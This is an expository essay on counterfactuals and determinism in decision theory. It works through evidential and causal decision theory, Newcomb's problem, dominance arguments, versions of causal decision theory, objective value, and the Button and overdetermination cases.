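# Counterfactuals and determination in decision theory

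## Background: actions, suppositions and settled facts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know what each available action will lead to. Most decision theorists start from the idea that an action is as good a choice as the results she can expect from it. Applying this idea requires an account of what follows from each action, including the actions she will never perform. One account uses counterfactuals, statements of the form "if the agent did A, outcome O would follow". Another uses facts that the choice does not affect, such as the past and the laws of nature, to work out what is possible if the agent does A.

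The choice of account makes no difference to most decisions. A problem arises when facts the agent cannot influence, such as the past and the laws taken together, allow only one action. Every other action on her list then conflicts with those facts, and it is no longer obvious what she should imagine when she weighs it. Philosophers have proposed several answers, which lead to opposite choices in some decisions.

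### Options, outcomes and the common formula

The philosopher Boris Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out a framework that most decision theorists share. An agent has options, which are propositions such as "I take the umbrella", no two of which can be true together. She has credences, degrees of belief that run from 0 to 1. She also assigns a value V, a number, to each possible world, meaning each complete way things could go, and the worlds with the same value make up an outcome O. The utility of an option A, which measures how choiceworthy it is, is then

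U(A) = Σ_O Cr_A(O) · V(O)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and Cr_A(O) is her credence in O on the supposition that she does A. An option is rationally permissible if no other option has a higher utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Her credence in rain is 0.6. Walking dry but encumbered has value 5 for her, getting wet has value 0, and walking dry with free hands has value 10. Taking the umbrella has utility 5, because she gets 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

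The values have to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which outcome is better. Suppose the same three outcomes have the values 4, 2 and 8, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Taking the umbrella then comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should now leave it.

### Two ways of supposing

The umbrella calculation used 0.6 as the credence in rain for both options, which is a substantive assumption about supposition. To suppose an action is to assume it for the sake of assessing it and to adjust one's other credences accordingly. There is more than one way to adjust them, so rival decision theories can share the options, the values and the formula above but differ in how they get Cr_A from the agent's actual credences.

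Ordinary language marks the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've". If some other lone fanatic shot Kennedy for reasons of his own, the first sentence is true, because someone did kill Kennedy, and the second is false, because nobody stood ready to take the fanatic's place. We evaluate the first sentence by adding an assumption to what we know about the actual world, and the second by considering how things would have gone differently.

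Evidential decision theory (EDT) adjusts credences in the first way. It sets Cr_A(O) equal to the ordinary conditional credence Cr(O | A), the credence that A and O are both true divided by the credence that A is true. EDT therefore counts in an action's favor every good outcome that the action is evidence for. Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of theories on which outcomes must depend on options causally and not just evidentially, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it. Its best-known version sets Cr_A(O) equal to the agent's credence in the counterfactual "if I did A, O would follow". Philosophers usually evaluate that counterfactual by looking at the closest worlds, those in which the agent does A but which otherwise differ least from the actual world.

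The two theories disagree if the example is changed slightly. Suppose that air pressure drops before rain, and that the drop makes the walker a little more inclined to take her umbrella. She cannot detect this influence in herself (if she could, she would take it into account before choosing), but she knows about the pattern from past walks. Her credence in rain is 0.8 given that she takes the umbrella and 0.4 given that she leaves it, and she thinks she is equally likely to do either, so her overall credence in rain is still 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5, as before. On EDT, leaving it is now worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should leave it, because leaving it is evidence that it will stay dry. On the counterfactual version of CDT, she should reason that her choice does not affect whether it rains, so she should use her overall credence of 0.6. Leaving the umbrella is then worth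 4, and she should take it.

EDT and CDT disagree about how to weigh dependency hypotheses, which are complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on her options. A rough example is "It will rain whatever I do, and I will get wet if I have no umbrella." The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports David Lewis's point that, conditional on any such hypothesis, the two theories plausibly assign each option the same utility. On EDT the walker weighs the hypotheses separately for each option, by her credence in them given that option, while on CDT she uses the same weights for every option. So the theories agree wherever the options are no evidence about the states, as in the original walk.

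Unlike CDT, EDT also requires the agent to have a credence that she will do A, because its conditional credence is a ratio with that credence as the denominator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that someone who is still deliberating should not assign any probabilities to her own options. If they are right, EDT's formula is undefined.

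### Determinism

The weather is one of many facts that the walker's choice does not affect. Determinism is the thesis that such facts together settle everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says this requires that the world have a well-defined state at every time, that there be laws of nature that hold at all places and times, and that the laws and the state at one time together logically entail the state at all other times, or at least all later ones. "Determination" here therefore means entailment, the relation between the premises of a proof and its conclusion.

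The state of the world in 1900 entails that a certain man walks to his fridge for a beer during a football match only because it entails the entire physical state of the world at that moment. The state of a smaller region would not be enough. For example, a complete description of the solar system a month ago omits the starlight that entered it yesterday, and someone may stay out in the garden tonight because of that light.

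For many physical theories, the entailment also runs from the present to the past, which matters a good deal for decisions. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara (2024) states Lewis's definition, on which laws are deterministic if and only if any two worlds that obey them are either always exactly alike or never exactly alike. Suppose two worlds obey the same deterministic laws, and a woman raises her arm at noon in one but keeps it down in the other. Because the worlds differ at noon, they also differ at every earlier moment, though perhaps only in the positions of a few particles.

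Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict what will happen. A being that is part of the world could not do the computation, and in chaotic systems tiny errors about the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the doctrine that certain events will happen no matter what we do. In a deterministic world, what happens often depends on what people do, even though the world's earlier state and the laws of nature entail what they do.

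### Why the past and the laws cannot both stay fixed

Someone weighing her options should not treat facts outside her influence as open. To make this precise, Kment counts a fact as unaffected by a decision if it is neither a causal result of the decision nor one of the options or the denial of one. He argues that when an agent supposes any of her options, she should hold fixed whatever she is certain is such a fact. Worlds where that fact does not hold are irrelevant to her, and dwelling on them is wishful thinking. The laws of nature are unaffected, and so is the past if causes never come after their effects.

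*Decision-making under determinism* (Schwarz 2014) shows that holding fixed everything you cannot control leads to an impasse. Suppose you can raise your arm or lower it. Raising it may be evidence that your twin raised theirs in a similar situation yesterday, but you have no control over what your twin did, so you hold it fixed. Your choice may also be evidence about the laws of nature, which you hold fixed for the same reason. But if the laws are deterministic and you are going to lower your arm, the distant past and the laws together entail that you lower it. No possible world has that past, those laws and your arm raised, so you cannot suppose that you raise it while holding both the past and the laws fixed.

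Schwarz thinks the difficulty arises because the facts outside an agent's control are not closed under logical consequence. Under determinism, the position of your arm follows from the past and the laws. You control neither of these, but you do seem to control your arm. Kment adds that, under determinism, the laws plus yesterday's complete state are true in exactly the same possible worlds as the laws plus tomorrow's complete state. The conjunction about yesterday is unaffected by what you decide today, but the one about tomorrow may well be affected, since tomorrow's state includes the effects of your decision. So whether a fact is unaffected by your decision depends on what the fact is about, as well as on the worlds in which it holds.

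The usual textbook decision table has a row for each action and a column for each state. It hides the problem because it assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that no state rules out any act. Rain, for example, is compatible with taking an umbrella and with leaving it, so someone deciding whether to take one can fill in both cells of the rain column. The assumption fails if each column is a complete description of the past together with deterministic laws. Each column then rules out every action but one, and the other cells in that column describe impossible situations.

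A theorist who wants to fill in those cells has to give something up. Lewis gives up the actual laws. On his account of counterfactuals, the closest world where you raise your arm matches actual history until shortly before you act, when a small violation of the actual laws, a "miracle", makes your arm rise. Cian Dorr and others keep the laws and give up the actual past, so that the closest world had a slightly different microscopic history all along. Schwarz explores the more radical idea of assessing options without looking at possible worlds in which the agent takes them. An action could instead be treated as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state, including states that exclude the action. He is uneasy about this idea because the answers to what else would be true in such a case contradict one another, and it is unclear what value a contradictory outcome has.

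This problem does not affect the walker's decision. Whether we suppose a tiny miracle in her brain at breakfast or a slightly different arrangement of particles in the distant past, the weather is the same for her purposes. The choice between varying the laws and varying the past starts to matter when an agent's payoff depends on the laws or on the exact state of the past.

### Two contrasts that are easy to run together

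The contrast between what would happen if someone acted differently and what given facts leave possible is separate from the contrast between notions defined by an agent's beliefs, evidence or standpoint and notions that apply whatever she thinks. It is easy to merge the two by picturing counterfactuals as exercises of the agent's imagination and determination as a matter of objective fact.

An example of Frank Jackson's, which McNamara retells, helps to separate suppositions from settled facts. Fred teeters on the edge of a tall building and then steps down. A bystander remarks that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. If determinism is true, the past and the laws made it impossible for Fred to jump. The bystander's remark is still true, because there was no net and the pavement was a long way below. So a counterfactual can be true of an action that the settled facts exclude. Its truth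 also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, since a jump would have killed Fred even if everyone present had believed there was a net.

A second bystander might object that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. McNamara thinks both bystanders may be right, because "if" picks out different worlds in the two conversations. In one conversation, the past up to the jump is as it was, and in the other, it contains a net. The meaning of the sentence therefore depends on context, but once the context settles which worlds are in question, the speaker's beliefs do not affect what happens to Fred in them or whether the sentence is true. For decisions, CDT ordinarily uses the reading that keeps the past as it was.

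Determination is likewise a matter of fact, so it can guide a choice only through what the agent believes about it. In a bet due to McNamara, you may accept or decline. If you accept, you win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept, and otherwise you lose $1. Someone certain of determinism should accept, because she believes that if she accepts, the past and the laws determine that she does, and she wins $1. Someone certain that the past leaves both choices open should decline, because he believes that his choice is not determined and that accepting would lose him $1. Their different beliefs make it rational for her to accept and for him to decline, even if they live in the same world under the same laws.

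Every theory that uses the common formula depends on the agent's standpoint, because the formula uses her credences. The theories disagree about whether those credences should be about the truth of counterfactuals, the outcomes given that she acts, or what is possible together with the facts she cannot affect.

### What one ought to do, in fact and in one's own position

The same distinction applies to the word "ought". In an example from Kment, someone has rolled a fair six-sided die. One of two boxes, X and Y, holds $1,000, and the other holds nothing. The money is in X if the roll was a one and in Y if it was any other number. You must take one box. The die did land on one, but you do not know that. Objectively, you ought to take X, because the money is there. Subjectively, you ought to take Y, because your credence that the money is in Y is 5/6, which gives Y an expected value of about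 $833, against about $167 for X. Taking Y is rational even though it leaves you with nothing. Decision theory is about the subjective "ought".

Many theorists connect the two through an option's objective value, which is how good the option is given the facts, known and unknown. A rational agent would like to maximise objective value, but she does not know what it is, so she maximises her best estimate of it. However, Ahmed and Spencer (2020) argue in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* that EDT is incompatible with options having objective values at all. They disagree about what to conclude from this, and one of them is inclined to give up objective value.

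An account of an option's objective value has to settle which facts count. On the counterfactual view, the value is that of what would happen if the agent took the option. Kment proposes instead the value of the outcome in the worlds where she takes it and every fact unaffected by her choice is just as it actually is. Suppose you are choosing between boxes X and Y, and a die already rolled has settled that X contains $1,000. If the past and the laws of nature leave both choices possible, X is worth $1,000 on either view. But suppose they determine that you take Y. It is still true that if you took X, you would get $1,000, so X is still worth $1,000 on the counterfactual view. On Kment's view, X's value is undefined, rather than zero, because no possible world combines your taking X with all the unaffected facts. Kment accepts this, and has the agent estimate an option's value on the assumption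 that it is compossible with those facts, meaning that it can be true together with them. That is enough for the subjective "ought". The objective "ought" is harder to explain, because in a deterministic world only the option you actually take would have an objective value, and it becomes hard to say why you ought to have taken X.

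## Newcomb's problem and counterfactual expected utility

Each choice was modest evidence about the weather for the walker with the umbrella. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in 1969, each choice is very strong evidence about a fact that the choice cannot affect. EDT and CDT recommend opposite choices in this problem, and many philosophers took up CDT because they thought EDT's recommendation was wrong.

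Kment presents the problem as a game show. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You will receive the opaque box either way, and you only decide whether to take the transparent one as well. Yesterday an oracle predicted your decision. A mechanism then put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted you would leave the transparent one, and nothing if she predicted you would take it. You are 99% confident that she predicted correctly, whichever choice you suppose you make. You are also certain that nothing you do now affects what she predicted. Philosophers call leaving the transparent box "one-boxing" and taking it "two-boxing".

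### Two calculations

EDT weighs each payoff by your credence in it given that you choose the option. If each dollar has a value of 1, the utilities are

one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With these sums, it recommends one-boxing whenever your confidence in the oracle's prediction is above 50.05%.

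The counterfactual version of CDT goes back to a paper first published in 1978. In it, Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, propose that someone facing a major decision should go through the available acts and ask what would happen if she performed each one. Suppose you think you are equally likely to one-box and to two-box. Your credence that the million is in the opaque box is then 0.5. You are certain that the box would have the same contents whichever option you took, so you use 0.5 for both:

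one-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

The $1,000 advantage does not depend on the figure of 0.5. If your credence in the million is p, one-boxing is worth $(p × 1,000,000) and two-boxing is worth $(p × 1,000,000 + 1,000). A player who becomes certain that she will two-box has a credence of only 0.01 in the million, so for her one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. She expects to do badly, but thinks she would do $1,000 worse by leaving the transparent box.

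### Arguments that do without expected value

One-boxers usually reject the formula behind CDT's calculation, and two-boxers reject the one behind EDT's. As Spencer and Wells point out in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, neither calculation can therefore settle the dispute. The standard argument for two-boxing uses no expected values. The opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. If it contains the million, you get $1,001,000 by two-boxing and $1,000,000 by one-boxing. If it is empty, you get $1,000 by two-boxing and nothing by one-boxing. Either way you get $1,000 more by two-boxing, so you should two-box.

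This argument needs a dominance principle, which rules out an option if another is better in every possible state. The principle is false without some restriction, as both sides agree. In an example from Spencer and Wells, an extortionist approaches a moviegoer in a parking lot. He will leave her windshield alone if she pays him $10 and smash it if she doesn't. If the states are that the windshield is intact when she returns and that it is broken, she is $10 better off in each state if she has not paid, so the principle rules out paying. But a new windshield costs $1,000, so she should obviously pay. The reasoning goes wrong because her choice affects which state comes about.

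Two-boxers restrict the principle to states that the agent knows she has no causal influence over. This version, which Spencer and Wells call Causal Dominance, applies to the contents of the opaque box but not to the windshield. An evidentialist can instead restrict the principle to states that the options provide no evidence about, in which case it does not apply to Newcomb's problem. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole difference between the theories to this choice of restriction. EDT requires the states in a decision table to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent. So although the dominance argument makes two-boxing look attractive, anyone who accepts its principle has already sided with CDT on the main issue.

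Kment also gives an argument for two-boxing, adapted from Nozick. You already know that if you could see into the opaque box, you would two-box whether it held the million or nothing. It seems reasonable to do what you know you would do with more information, so you should two-box. The argument is awkward for evidentialists because EDT also recommends two-boxing after looking. Once you know what the box contains, your choice is no longer evidence about it, and only the extra $1,000 matters. So an evidentialist would one-box before looking even though she can foresee that she would two-box after looking, whatever she saw.

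One-boxers often reply that they end up richer. If many people play the game, those who one-box will win about $990,000 on average and those who two-box about $11,000. Spencer and Wells answer that the two groups have different opportunities. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always choose in one that contains $1,000. One-boxers could therefore end up richer even if they choose badly and two-boxers choose well. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) adds that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases where the first does better on average and cases where the second does. He also describes a case with a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse.

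Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think Causal Dominance is false. In one of their counterexamples, an agent must press a white or a black button, with either hand, and she receives the contents of the box connected to that button. One box contains $100 and the other is empty. Yesterday a predictor guessed which button she would press and put the $100 in the box connected to the other button. The agent gets an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

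Whatever is in the boxes, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. Causal Dominance therefore rules out using the left hand. But people who use their right hand win 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 5 = $15 on average, while people who use their left hand win $50 on average. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand. In their view, two-boxers can't explain this difference the way they explain the wealth of one-boxers, because everyone here chooses in a room with the same $105 in it. Kment also rejects the unrestricted form of Causal Dominance, for a reason involving predetermined choices.

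Spencer and Wells replace the principle with one about guidance. They define the actual value of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it, and hold that an agent should maximise actual value whenever it can guide her. It can guide her only if she is in a position to know that a particular option has the highest actual value, and is still in that position on the supposition that she chooses it. Two-boxing meets this condition. You know that two-boxing would get you $1,000 more, and you would still know it if you learned that you were about to two-box. The agent with the two buttons does not know which button has the money behind it, so actual value cannot guide her. The quantity that CDT maximises cannot guide her either, because once she expects to press one button with her right hand, she has reason to think that the money is behind the other.

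This argument does not rely on Causal Dominance, but it still depends on counterfactuals. An option's actual value is the value of what would happen if you chose it, so two-boxing has the higher actual value only if the opaque box's contents would have been the same had you chosen differently.

### Closest worlds and the small violation of law

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the usual account of counterfactual statements. Roughly, "if I did A, O would follow" is true if O holds in all the closest worlds where I do A. If the world is deterministic and I do not do A, none of these worlds can have both the actual past and the actual laws, so the account needs a rule for weighing differences in the past against differences in the laws.

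Lewis's rule holds almost all of the past fixed. Suppose the world is deterministic and you two-box, as the oracle predicted. To work out what would have happened if you had one-boxed, we keep everything as it actually was until just before you decide, including yesterday's prediction that you would two-box and the opaque box left empty as a result. Then something happens that the actual laws do not allow, perhaps a few neurons firing when they should not, and you leave the transparent box. From then on, everything obeys the laws again. You open the opaque box and find it empty, so you would have received nothing if you had one-boxed.

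For this to work, the small violation of law must come after the oracle's prediction. If it came earlier, she might notice the difference in you and predict one-boxing, and then the million would be in the box.

Lewis's rule also means that if you are going to two-box, the oracle makes a mistake in the world where you one-box. Gibbard and Harper accept this even if the oracle is in fact always right. On their view, if you are going to two-box, the statement "if I one-boxed, she would have predicted it" is false.

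Ordinary speakers do not always keep the past fixed in this way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives an example from Kent Bach about someone who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep and who got up at 8am today. If he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading because it reasons from a later event to an earlier one. On this reading, it is natural to say that if you one-boxed, the oracle would have predicted it and the million would be there. If you have a credence of 0.99 in that counterfactual and in the matching one about two-boxing, the counterfactual formula gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as EDT.

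Kevin Dorst thinks this sort of problem forces followers of Gibbard and Harper either to accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or to stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals. However, *Two-boxing is irrational* allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they want. That seems right, and the stipulation is enough to make the theory recommend two-boxing. But a stipulation about the meaning of "would" cannot show that an agent should care about what would happen in that sense, so the arguments in the previous section have to show it.

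Two-boxing requires only that the contents of the opaque box stay the same. An account that keeps the laws and slightly changes the distant past can also meet this requirement, as long as the changed past contains the same prediction.

### The versions of causal decision theory

Gibbard and Harper's formula is the simplest version of CDT. Later causal decision theorists thought it assumed too much. According to Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the main versions differ in how they interpret counterfactuals and in how much they take to be determinate, meaning how much there is a fact of the matter about. Writing A □→ O for "if I did A, O would follow", Stalnaker and Gibbard and Harper define the utility of an option as

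U₁(A) = Σ_O Cr(A □→ O) · V(O)

This formula requires a fact about which outcome each option would lead to. Gallow illustrates what goes wrong without one. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin, and for $100 you can buy a bet that pays $1 if it lands heads. If you buy the bet, you will lose either $99 or $100. Now suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false, and your credence in each is zero. The formula therefore gives the bet a utility of 0, the same as refusing it, and so permits you to take it.

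Lewis's version weighs dependency hypotheses instead:

U₂(A) = Σ_K Cr(K) · V(A ∧ K)

Here V(A ∧ K) is the average value of the worlds where you do A and the hypothesis K is true, weighted by your credences. Lewis took a dependency hypothesis to be a set of counterfactuals, one for each option, about what the objective chances would be if you chose that option. This requires only a fact about what the coin's chances would be, not about how it would land. If you are certain that the coin would have a 50% chance of landing heads, the bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, and you should refuse it.

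Brian Skyrms used the same formula as Lewis but understood K differently, because he thought ordinary counterfactuals were too ambiguous to build a theory on. For him, K is a maximally specific proposition about the factors outside the agent's influence when she decides that are causally relevant to what her action leads to. Together with the action, these factors determine the chances of the outcomes. Gallow takes "determine" to mean that those chances hold in every possible world where K is true and the agent performs the action. In Newcomb's problem, for example, K might include the claim that the opaque box contains the million. You get $1,001,000 in every world where that is true and you two-box.

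Skyrms's version of CDT already relies on determination and doesn't need to rank worlds by closeness. Skyrms even explained counterfactuals in terms of determination. On his account, "if I did A, the chance of C would be x" is true if and only if A and the factors outside my influence together determine a chance of x for C. Lewis instead started from the ordinary reading of counterfactuals and used them to say what depends on what.

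Skyrms's formula works only if each K is compatible with every option. The contents of a box are compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing, but a K that included the complete past and a full set of deterministic laws would leave V(A ∧ K) undefined for every option but one. Limiting K to factors that are causally relevant to the outcome avoids this in Newcomb's problem. It is less clear that this restriction helps when the payoff depends on the complete past or on the laws.

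Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce use a method called imaging, which does not assume that even the chances are determinate. For each world W and action A, an imaging function spreads the credence in W over worlds where the agent does A, according to how things would or might go if she did A. Adding up the results for all the worlds gives a new set of credences Cr^A, and the utility of the option is

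U₃(A) = Σ_W Cr^A(W) · V(W)

Newcomb's problem shows how imaging differs from the conditional credences that EDT uses. A player who thinks she is equally likely to one-box and to two-box has these credences:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Two-boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

To get her credences given two-boxing, she discards the top row and scales up the bottom one, which makes her credence in the million 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01. To image on two-boxing, she moves each number in the top row down to the cell below it, because the box would have had the same contents if she had two-boxed. Her credence in the million is then 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5, the figure in the CDT calculation above.

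Joyce does not think there must always be a fact about what the chance of an outcome C would be. He therefore only requires the imaged credence in C to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the agent's expectation of C's chance if she acted, and the upper bound is one minus her expectation of the chance that C would not occur if she acted. When the chances are determinate, the bounds are the same and the imaged credence equals the expected chance.

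Gallow proves that under certain assumptions these theories agree on the utility of every option. The formulas of Lewis and of Sobel and Joyce agree if the counterfactual chances are determinate, imaging follows those chances, and the agent has no evidence about the future that should override her knowledge of the chances. All of them agree with the simple formula if, in addition, each option would lead to a particular outcome with chance 1 and the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Kment points out that the known bets on the past and the laws meet the simple formula's requirement. If they are counterexamples to that formula, they are also counterexamples to Lewis's and Joyce's, so adding chances to the theory will not help with them.

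### Evidential decision theory and objective value

Two-boxers say that a player who one-boxes certainly forgoes $1,000. *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* generalizes this complaint into an argument that EDT is incompatible with options having objective values. Its key premise is that if options have objective values, it is always rationally permissible to choose an option when you are certain that it has a higher objective value than any other. Ahmed and Spencer argue that if EDT is true and options have objective values, choosing such an option is sometimes impermissible.

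Ahmed and Spencer argue that objective value is always "Newcombizable", so a different account of it would not rescue EDT. They think two less general arguments against EDT fail, one from Newcomb's problem itself and one based on what they call Expectationism. The argument from Newcomb's problem assumes that an option's objective value is the value of what would happen if you chose it. On that assumption, you can be certain that two-boxing has the higher objective value, and EDT still forbids it. But an evidentialist could reply that objective value is something else.

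Suppose an agent can do A or B and thinks that only two worlds are possible. In one world she does A, and the objective values of A and B are 1 and 0. In the other she does B, and their objective values are 11 and 10. A is better by 1 in both worlds, so she is certain that A is better than B. But given that she does A she gets 1, and given that she does B she gets 10, so according to EDT she should do B. Any account of objective value that allows a pair of worlds like these produces a version of Newcomb's problem.

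Spencer and Wells note that CDT and EDT can both treat an option's utility as an expectation of its actual value. CDT uses your present credences for every option, while EDT estimates each option's value on the assumption that you take it. If you assume that you will one-box, one-boxing has an expected actual value of 990,000 and two-boxing has 991,000. If you assume that you will two-box, the values are 10,000 and 11,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more on either assumption, but EDT recommends one-boxing because it compares the 990,000 from the first assumption with the 11,000 from the second.

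Schwarz, in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, describes a moral version of the problem. Objective consequentialism is the view that people ought to do whatever would lead to the best outcome, given all the facts, known and unknown. Suppose the boxes contain units of moral value instead of dollars, and the player cares about exactly what is valuable according to the moral theory. She knows that she objectively ought to two-box, since that would lead to a better outcome whatever the opaque box contains. According to EDT, two-boxing would be irrational for her. Schwarz grants that this is not a contradiction, but he finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for doing what she knows she morally ought to do.

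His example requires an agent who knows which option is better but not how good either one is. If she also knew what the opaque box contained, two-boxing would be rational according to EDT, and the conflict would disappear.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, calls it a platitude that it is always permissible to knowingly choose your best option, a claim closely related to the key premise. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, argues that CDT conflicts with this platitude. His example is Casey, who must take one of two envelopes, c and d. Yesterday his fairy godmother predicted which one he would take, and he is certain that she was right. Suppose, for instance, that she put $1 in c if she predicted c, or $100 in d if she predicted d, and left the other envelope empty. Casey is 99% confident that he will take c, and Gallow thinks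 this can be enough for him to know it. If so, he also knows that c contains $1 and d contains nothing. But CDT gives c a utility of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and d a utility of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it forbids him to take the envelope he knows to be better.

Spencer holds that you cannot know that one option is better than another if you assign the other a higher expected value. Gallow replies with an example about height. Suppose you know that Grant is six feet tall, and you are 99% sure that Emilia is five feet tall. There is a 1% chance that a growth ray has made her 200 feet tall. Her expected height is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 6.95 feet. If the ray did not hit her, you can still know that Grant is taller. Similarly, it can be rational to buy insurance even if you know you will not need it, because knowledge leaves some probability of error and the loss would be large.

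If Gallow is right, the premise is false when stated in terms of knowledge. Ahmed and Spencer state it in terms of certainty, and Casey's case is not a counterexample to that version. If he were certain that he would take c, he would give no credence to $100 being in d, and CDT would recommend c. More generally, CDT uses the same weights to average each option's objective values, so an option that is better in every state to which the agent gives some credence always has the higher average. The restriction to certainty is also well motivated, because insurance makes sense when there is a small chance of a large loss, but someone who is certain that an option is best gives no credence to any state in which another would have been better. The two-button case is not a counterexample either, because the agent is never certain that any one option is the best of the four.

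An evidentialist who accepts the premise must deny that options always have objective values. On Kment's account, for example, an option has no objective value if the unaffected facts rule it out. If those facts determine that you one-box, two-boxing has no objective value, so you cannot be certain that it has the higher value. But an evidentialist who takes this view can no longer say that someone whom those facts determined to take the empty box Y objectively ought to have taken X.

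## Two buttons: causing a result without making a difference

Two-boxers hold that an agent should judge her options by what they would bring about. This could mean either the results an option would cause or the results that would follow if she took it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better on both readings, because leaving the transparent box would neither cause the million to be in the opaque box nor change whether it is there. The two readings support different choices when something else would produce the same result if the option did not.

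### Pressing before Mary

Kment describes such a case, which has the same structure as an earlier one by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. You and Mary each have a button. If either of you presses your button today, the Department of World Improvement will make the world better tomorrow morning. The Department responds to the first press and then disconnects both buttons. Yours disappears at 8pm and Mary's at midnight. You are certain that she will press hers shortly after 8pm, whatever you do. You want the world to improve, you do not care what causes the improvement, and nothing else is at stake.

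If you press, your press causes the improvement and Mary's does nothing, but if you don't press, hers causes it. Your press would be a preempting cause, one that brings about a result and stops another potential cause from doing so. In *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, Baumgartner and Glynn (2013) distinguish an actual cause, which helps to bring about the effect, from a preempted backup, which could do so but isn't operative on that occasion.

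Kment uses the case against a principle he calls Optimal Effect, which tells you to choose an option whose causal effects have the highest expected value. He states it in words. Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Inuitive Causal Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a rule of this kind:

U(A) = Σ_O Cr(A causes O) · V(A ∧ O)

Let an improved world have a value of 1 and an unimproved one a value of 0. You are certain that pressing would cause the improvement and that not pressing would not, so the rule gives

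pressing: 1 × 1 = 1

not pressing: 0 × 1 = 0

The counterfactual formula uses your credence that the world would improve if you took each option. You are certain that it would improve either way:

pressing: 1 × 1 = 1

not pressing: 1 × 1 = 1

Kment thinks the tie is correct, which seems right. The rule that rewards causing ranks pressing higher only because you would get credit for the improvement, and you do not care about credit. EDT also gives a tie, since you are certain of the improvement given either option.

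Pressing does no harm in Button, so following the wrong rule doesn't leave you worse off. It can leave you much worse off in one of Céspedes's cases. Suzy only wants a bottle to break. Her chance of hitting it today is low and Billy's is high, say 0.2 and 0.9, but he will not throw if she does. On the counterfactual formula, throwing is worth 0.2 and holding back is worth 0.9. If holding back doesn't count as causing Billy's stone to break the bottle, the rule that rewards causing gives 0.2 for throwing and 0 for holding back. By that rule, Suzy should throw, which lowers the chance that the bottle breaks from 0.9 to 0.2. Céspedes calls this advice "maybe" irrational, which seems too mild given that Suzy cares only about the bottle.

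A defender of the rule could reply that omissions are causes too, so not pressing may also cause the world to improve, by leaving Mary's button connected. Céspedes notes that the rule can then recommend indifference in cases of preemption. But an agent surely doesn't need a theory of omissions to know that she has no reason to press. The reply also fails in cases of symmetrical overdetermination, where two causes are each sufficient for a result and neither interferes with the other. If Suzy's and Billy's stones would hit the bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to break it, her throw would be one of the causes of its breaking. Holding back wouldn't help Billy's stone break the bottle, so the rule still recommends that she throw.

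### Determination and difference-making

Button separates causing a result from making a difference to it. This may seem surprising, because people often find causes by asking what made a difference. Kment (2010), in *Causation*, traces the connection between causing and making a difference to two ideas that David Hume introduced as if they were the same. The determination idea is that the causes of an event leave no alternative to it. In a deterministic world, this means that all the causes together with the laws of nature are sufficient for the effect. The difference-making idea is that the effect would not have happened without the cause, which makes each cause necessary in the circumstances.

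In Button, if you press, then your press, the wiring and the Department's routine together determine that the world will improve. So your press belongs to a set of causes that fits the determination idea. But your press does not fit the difference-making idea, because the world would have improved even if you hadn't pressed.

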